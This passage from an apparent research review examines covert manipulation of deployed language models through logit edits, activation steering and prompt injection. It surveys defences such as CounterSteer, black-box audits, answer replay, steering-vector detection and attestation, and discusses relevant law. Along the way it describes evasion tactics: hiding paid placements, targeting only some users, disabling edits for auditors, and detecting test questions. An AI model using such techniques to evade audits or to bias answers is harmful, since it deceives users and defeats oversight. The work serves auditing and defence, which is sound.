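| Product searches, prompt | 52.5 | 36.3 | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| Product searches, logit edit | 74.8 | 77.3 | 82.0 | 80.8 |

On product searches, the logit edit more than doubled the trust score without making the advertisement more noticeable or more inviting. This would suit an operator who wanted to hide a paid placement. But the prompted replies to these searches averaged only 43 tokens, against 582 with AdSteer, so the judge may have preferred fuller answers. AdSteer's input averaged 425 tokens, while the bare search averaged about 5, which suggests that its prompt also contained product information. If so, the comparison is between a prompt alone and a prompt with a logit edit.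 The scores also don't measure how often each method got the brand into the answer.

Prompting a model to favour a brand can have the opposite effect. In *The Injection Paradox* (2026), models read 40 documents and then recommended wireless earbuds. When the documents contained planted instructions that explicitly told the model to favour a brand, safety-trained models suppressed that brand. A steering vector or a logit edit would probably not cause this reaction, because it adds no instruction to the text the model reads.

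An operator's instruction can also be fragile. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models with system prompts that instructed them to make sponsored recommendations. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored option 45 percent of the time, but never did so when the user added a request of about thirty tokens for a comparison. The best rewrite of the system prompt reduced the rate only to 26 percent. Nobody seems to have tested whether a steering vector that promotes a brand would still work after the same request.

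Text without any instruction may work better. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) speculates that the enthusiastic tone of a product page could affect a model's sense of its own persona and make it more likely to recommend a purchase. A seller could try thousands of versions of a page in hours and keep the most effective, probably without breaking any law. The page would then have some of the effect of a steering vector, without the seller having access to the model's internals.

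### Steering a model to ignore injected instructions

The two kinds of attack also interact, because an injected instruction has to act through the model's activations. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses this for defence. It compares activations from cases where a model followed an instruction hidden in retrieved text with cases where it did not, and takes the difference as a vector for treating text as an instruction. It then subtracts this vector from the activations at every token of retrieved text, leaving those for the user's message and the reply unchanged. It does this whether or not the text contains an attack, so an attacker has no detector to fool.

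The table gives attack success rates in percent, without and with the defence. The single-step tests cover the kinds of attack that worked on each model. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which a model uses tools over several steps. The last column compares the defended model's success on normal AgentDojo tasks with the undefended model's.

| Model | Single-step attacks | AgentDojo attacks | Normal tasks, % of original |
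|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98 → 0–13.5 | 47.5 → 7.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100 → 0–17.3 | 48.9 → 7.2 | 94.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87–96 → 0–3.8 | 23.9 → 0.6 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81 → 1.9 | 22.2 → 5.6 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 → 3.8 | 10.0 → 5.0 | 100 |

CounterSteer also held up fairly well against attackers who adapted to it. An automated attacker that repeatedly rewrote its text based on the model's responses succeeded 67 percent of the time on undefended gpt-oss-20b and 17.5 percent of the time with the defence. Even an attacker who knew the exact vector and could compute gradients through the defended model succeeded in 2 of 52 cases.

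To check that the vector controlled the behaviour, Russinovich also added it instead of subtracting it. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the success rate of injected instructions from 13.5 to 55.8 percent. An intruder who could steer the model might therefore use the vector to make it more likely to follow instructions planted in web pages. Steering alone is bad at specifying precise content, but the planted instructions would supply it.

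Yu, Xing and colleagues (*Readable Before Actionable*, 2026) provide further evidence that injections depend on particular internal states. They took runs where a Qwen model had resisted an injection and replaced its state at one layer with the state from a run where it had obeyed. The attack then succeeded 65.4 percent of the time. The reverse swap lowered success to 15.2 percent in runs where the model had obeyed. Their steering edits worked when applied just before the model acted or on the injected text, but had little effect at random positions. Vectors made for one source of text, such as tool outputs, also transferred poorly to others, such as stored memories, so an operator may need a separate vector for each source.

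CounterSteer was much weaker against attacks that kept the legitimate action but changed a detail, such as the content of an argument. A search over different wordings found a successful attack in 13 of 18 such cases, compared with 3 of 18 where the attacker wanted a different action. One attack that still worked was a fake item on a bill, which is false data and contains no instruction. CounterSteer is probably also weaker against biased content. A page that exaggerates the risk of war or praises a product contains no instructions, so removing the model's tendency to obey retrieved text may not stop the page from influencing the answer.

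### The three methods compared

The table brings together the practical differences.

| | Prompt attack | Activation steering | Logit edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Any text the model reads; a planted web page needs no account | White-box access, or an operator who installs the attacker's vector | Control of the sampling software, or an API's bias setting |
| Preparation cost | Minutes for a written instruction; often hours of computing for an optimised suffix | Examples, a vector, and tests of layers and strengths, repeated for each model | Almost none for a fixed word list; word counts or a trained scorer if the edit must suit the context |
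| Reach | Conversations that include the text; one page can affect several services | All or selected requests handled by the altered copy | All or selected requests on an altered server; only the customer's own users with an API setting |
| Visible trace | Words in a prompt, document or log | No added text; a vector, hook or changed weights on the server | No added text; a setting, plug-in or changed sampling code |
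| Defences that apply | Filters, training against injected instructions, CounterSteer, and requests for a comparison | Checks of running code and weights, tests of shared vectors, and training on disturbed activations | Checks of sampling code, plug-ins and settings |

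## Detecting a hidden intervention in a deployed model

Checking the running code or the sampling settings requires access to the server. An outside auditor, such as a regulator, a journalist or a business customer, usually has only black-box access. An auditor might suspect that an operator has biased an assistant toward a brand. With enough questions, the auditor can show that the assistant recommends that brand more often than a trusted copy of the model does. But the auditor can't tell from the answers alone whether the extra recommendations come from a logit edit, a steering vector, a hidden prompt or different weights.

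### Why answers can't identify the cause

Camargo proves this for logit edits. The proof starts from the result mentioned earlier, that a logit edit can turn the base model's distribution P into any served distribution Q that uses only tokens the base model could produce. Setting λ·s(w) to log(Q(w) / P(w)) gives

P'(w) ∝ P(w)·exp(log(Q(w) / P(w))) = Q(w)

Q already sums to one, so it needs no rescaling. If a second model's weights produce Q directly, with no edit, the two systems give every token the same probability. An observer therefore cannot distinguish them, however many answers they collect.

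In the laptop example, an operator could raise C's share from 20 to 25 percent with a logit edit, or by fine-tuning the model on reviews that favour C. If both methods produced the same probabilities everywhere, users would see no difference. The proposition covers a single token, but an edit that depends on the text so far can apply the same formula at every step, so the result extends to whole answers. The argument assumes that weights producing Q exist. A real model of a fixed size might only approximate Q, though telling a close match from an exact one could take an impractical number of samples.

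An observer can detect bias in a model's answers without being able to identify its cause. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) reports that the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt on three occasions in 2025. Its maker, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Users could see the answers but had to rely on the company for the explanation. The cause matters because it helps determine whether the model's maker, the operator, a business customer or an intruder is responsible.

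### How many answers an auditor needs

Suppose the trusted copy names C in 20 percent of its answers and the served system names it in 25 percent. The auditor asks both systems the same question many times, in a new conversation each time, and counts. The number of answers needed from each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.20 and 0.25, n is about 1,090. An auditor can realistically ask that many questions, but n grows quickly as the gap between the rates shrinks.

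| Comparison | Answers needed from the served system |
|---|---|
| 20% with 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% with 25%, if the auditor knows the trusted copy's rate exactly | 530 |
| 20% with 25%, as one of 100 such comparisons | 2,600 for each comparison |
| 1% with 1.3% | 20,000 |
| 20% with 20.5% | 101,000 |

The third row applies to an auditor who doesn't know which brand to suspect. Testing 100 brands at the usual 5 percent significance level would produce about five false alarms even if there were no hidden intervention, so each test needs a stricter threshold.

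The last row shows a selective intervention. If the operator raises C's rate to 25 percent for only one user in ten, the average across all users rises to just 20.5 percent. An auditor who can guess which users the rule targets and set up accounts that resemble them again needs only about 1,090 answers. If every audit account falls outside the target group, no number of answers will reveal the rule.

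An operator could also notice someone asking the same question a thousand times and switch the edit off for them. Auditors can reduce this risk by rewording the question and spreading the queries over many accounts, as long as they give the trusted copy the same mixture of wordings.

### What token probabilities, open weights and mirrored questions add

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. A single reply can then show that C had a 25 percent chance at the point where the name appeared, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate that rate by counting. But the operator could return the probabilities from before the edit. To check, the auditor can compare the reported probability with how often the name comes up, which takes about 530 answers. Most services don't return probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints (addresses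 where software can reach a model) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 164 returned them.

If a model's weights are open, an auditor can run a trusted copy and calculate its probabilities directly. But small differences in hardware and software change the text a model produces. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several commercial services running two open models, set to always choose the most likely token. The replies never exactly matched those from a local copy, so a mismatch in one answer is not evidence of tampering.

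*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes an audit that uses steering to strengthen or weaken a concept inside a model and measures how much the model's predictions change. The audit often found substantial bias where tests based on inputs and outputs found little. Because it examines only the model, it would miss an edit that the operator adds elsewhere in the serving stack.

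An outsider usually has no trusted copy of a closed model. Camargo suggests mirrored questions, such as "Compare Brand A with Brand B" and the same request with the names reversed. If the assistant prefers A in both orders, the order doesn't explain the preference, but A may be the better product. The auditor can control for quality by giving both brands the same description and swapping the names. A model with no preference between the names should then choose each brand half the time, and about 780 answers are enough to detect a brand that wins 55 percent of the time. A preference for one name would still not prove that anyone paid for it, because a model can learn to favor a famous brand from its training data.

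A slanted viewpoint is harder to count than a brand name. Camargo proposes using a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, then measuring whether the vector lies closer to one framing of the issue than to another. Repeating this across languages, locations and account histories could reveal a rule that treats some users differently. The result depends on the separate model, which may itself be slanted.

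### Testing which model a service runs

Researchers have built several tests to detect providers that secretly substitute one model for another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three unofficial resellers of well-known models using LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that sends chosen questions and matches the replies to known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed to match the model the reseller advertised. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was running, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. A test that compares the overall distribution of answers wrongly flagged 4.67 percent and missed 18.67 percent.

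Some of the matches are doubtful. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small could hardly score that high, so the resellers may have used a different substitute, or none.

A correct fingerprint match proves little about bias. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test, but they answered about 37 percent of medical questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had limited the model's reasoning to save money. A steered model could also pass, because LLMmap is meant to ignore small changes.

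*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that is more sensitive to changes in behaviour. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the service and 100 from a trusted copy of the model. The test scores every answer by how highly the trusted copy ranks its tokens, then finds where the service's answer falls among the other 100. If the models are the same, these positions should spread evenly from lowest to highest.

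Zhu and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5 percent and varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from none to all. Averaged over these shares, the test detected hidden jailbreak prompts 86 to 90 percent of the time and 4-bit rounding of the weights 39 to 64 percent of the time. For 8-bit rounding, the detection rate was 13 percent for one model and 5 percent, the same as the false-alarm rate, for two others.

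An alarm can be misleading. In one comparison, an older test flagged a commercial copy of Mistral in every trial because a space was missing at the start of each reply. After the researchers restored the space, the share of trials flagged fell to 21 percent.

Providers can also hide a substitution by using it only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20 percent of a large model's answers with answers from an 8-bit version, one test's chance of detecting the substitution fell to about 5 percent. They described how a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues used ordinary-looking prompts to make test questions harder to recognise, but did not test their method against a provider who knows how it works.

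Chauvin and colleagues compare a service with its earlier behaviour. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and check whether the average log probabilities of the likeliest tokens have shifted. On a benchmark of small changes to five open models, the method had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.915, meaning that an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one in 91.5 percent of random pairs. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes across 189 live endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

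This works well for changed weights, which affect almost every answer, but a rule that acts only on questions about laptops would leave the reply to "x" unchanged. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also relies on the first token of a reply, and would probably miss such a rule too unless the auditor chooses prompts on the subject it targets. Zhu and colleagues' test has a similar weakness, because if one ordinary prompt in 100 concerns laptops, an edit that favours C affects at most one of the 100 answers. None of these studies tested an edit that favours a brand or a viewpoint, so their detection rates are a poor guide to how often an auditor would find one.

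### Re-running the answer

A closer check repeats the calculation that produced a particular answer. The sampler generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that makes the sequence repeatable. In vLLM, for example, the sampler multiplies a random number g(w) for each token w by the temperature T, which controls how random the choice is, and adds the result to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total.

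Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use a trusted copy of the model and the same seed to find the token the sampler should have picked. For each token t that the provider sent, their score is

δ = max over w of [z(w) + T·g(w)] − [z(t) + T·g(t)]

The score is zero if the trusted copy picks the same token, which it did more than 98 percent of the time. Otherwise, the score measures how far the provider's token fell short of the copy's choice. With false alarms held to 1 percent, the method detected 4-bit rounding almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and on one model the basic method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the hardware varied.

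The method should also work on the edit that favours C. With a bonus of 0.3, about 50 recommendations in 1,000 replayed answers would differ from the trusted copy's, all of them in C's favour. Rounding errors would also change a few, but those changes should not systematically favour C. The auditor would have to check the brand names separately, because in answers of 300 tokens the edit directly changes only about one token in 6,000, too few to noticeably affect an average over the whole text.

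To do this, the auditor needs the weights, the seed and the provider's sampling code. The seed is unnecessary at a temperature of zero, where the sampler always picks the likeliest token. But a provider could intervene only at other temperatures. Testing at zero also misses small edits, such as the bonus of 0.3, which leaves A the likeliest token.

Karvonen and colleagues also developed a check on activations. The provider sends a compressed record of the model's activations with the answer, and the auditor compares it with the activations of a trusted copy. The check detected 4-bit rounding from two tokens, but it can't verify the sampling step. A dishonest provider could write an answer with a steered model, run the clean model over the finished text and send the clean model's activations.

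Replaying answers is most useful to an honest operator who fears an intruder. The operator has the weights, even if the public doesn't, and can record the seeds. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes sending answers to a separate server that re-runs them. The check is designed to catch someone smuggling out a model's weights inside its replies, but it flags any departure from normal operation, including bugs. It could therefore reveal weights altered in memory, if the intruder hasn't also reached the second server. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. The operator can reduce the work further by checking only a random sample of answers.

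### Whether a model can notice a steering vector

A model processes the added vector along with everything else in its residual stream, so it might be able to report the change. In 2025, Lindsey found that Claude models could do this, but not reliably. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on open models. When told that someone might have injected a "thought", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.8 percent of trials with a fairly weak vector and in none without a vector. Removing the model's refusal direction raised detection to 63.8 percent and false alarms to 7.3 percent. When the prompt didn't mention injections and only asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, it detected fewer vectors and raised more false alarms.

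Training improves detection. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report injected concepts and tested them on concepts that weren't in the training data. Before training, the models detected 0 to 8 percent of the injected vectors. After training, the best model detected 95.5 percent and the weakest 43.3 percent, and none produced false positives on unsteered prompts.

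The trained models recognised vectors similar to those they had seen rather than steering in general. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained them on vectors made by averaging activations. In tests of Gemma 2 9B, detection stayed near 90 percent for some other methods whose vectors pointed in a similar direction. It fell to 1 percent for vectors made with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most. An attacker who knew about the training could choose a method that the model misses. Detection was also near zero at low steering strengths, which an attacker would prefer for believable text.

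Detecting a steering vector didn't help the models resist it. On factual questions, vectors designed to produce a particular wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the training. One reason is that strong steering often garbled the original models' replies, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also damaged other abilities. Gemma 2 9B's score on a school mathematics test fell from 82.8 to 13 percent, although weakening the fine-tuning by a tenth raised it to 33.2 percent without reducing detection.

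Other studies suggest that a model's "yes" may not show that it detected an intervention. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injected vectors made the model more likely to say yes to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. This bias fully explained the model's apparent ability to detect the vectors. The effect may not apply to larger models, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* presents evidence that it can't fully explain Gemma's detections. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) counts detections only among coherent replies, which become rarer as the steering gets stronger. Its rates therefore overstate how often a strongly steered model would give a usable warning.

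A logit edit doesn't change the activations that produce the edited word, so the model could at most detect that the word was unlikely when it later processes it as input. A dishonest operator could also intercept the auditor's question or edit the model's reply. An honest operator might use self-reports as an additional warning sign, but an outside auditor can't rely on them.

### Attestation

Attestation addresses the cause directly. It uses hashes, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file. Camargo's version combines several of them into one signed record:

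R = Sign(H(weights), H(inference rules), H(sampler), H(code), time)

A trusted execution environment is protected hardware that hashes the inference rules, including any activation or logit edits. It signs the record with a key that the operator can't extract, and isolates the running program from the rest of the machine to guard against later changes in memory. An auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved versions.

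Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown from protection for Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens a second, just under 3 percent. With a single request, it fell by 15 percent. The slowdown may differ for larger models spread over many GPUs. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a calculation was correct, would remove the need to trust the hardware, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove one token from Llama 2 7B.

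A valid record shows that the measured program ran with the listed components, assuming that the hardware works as its maker claims and nobody has stolen the signing key. The record covers only the components the operator includes. Camargo's signed record leaves out the hidden prompt and any retrieved documents, so an operator could use either to favour C without changing a hash. Elsewhere in the same paper, Camargo proposes a fuller list that includes both. If a rule reads advertisers' bids from a separate file, the record has to cover that file too.

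The auditor also has to know that users' questions reach the attested machine. Otherwise, an operator could show the auditor a clean server and answer users from another, or rewrite replies after they leave the protected hardware. One solution is for the hardware to create the key that encrypts each user's connection, so that only the attested program can read the question and send the answer.

Even a complete record can't show whether a rule is fair. A hash can prove that the operator ran version 12 of a recommendation policy, but someone has to read version 12 to learn that it favours C, and then decide whether that is acceptable. Camargo therefore suggests letting authorised auditors inspect the rules privately and keeping a signed log of every change. The log would also help with complaints about past answers, since the rules may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

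### What the law requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An edit that leads one shopper in twenty to buy a slightly worse laptop probably doesn't meet the harm condition. Camargo points out that tiny effects on millions of people can add up to a large one, and that the law may be hard to apply to this kind of harm. Hidden steering that kept patients with chest pain away from hospital would meet the harm condition much more clearly.

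The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label advertisements and to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, which select or rank what users see. These duties were written for services such as social networks and marketplaces, which spread other people's content to the public. An assistant that writes a private reply may fall outside them, even if it serves the same purpose as a ranked list. Camargo treats the Act as a model for future rules and does not claim that it already requires operators to disclose logit edits.

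Under the US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, endorsers should disclose a connection to the seller that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement. A secret payment to make an assistant recommend C fits the purpose of this rule well, but it is less clear whether an assistant's answer counts as an endorsement and who the endorser would be. The guides are not binding law in themselves. They explain how the Commission applies the general ban on deceptive business practices, so it would still have to prove deception in each case. They also concern advertising, so they wouldn't cover an operator who slanted political answers out of conviction.

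None of these provisions requires an operator to attest its serving stack. A regulator who saw a suspicious pattern in an assistant's answers would still need records, testimony or access to the servers to establish who caused it.
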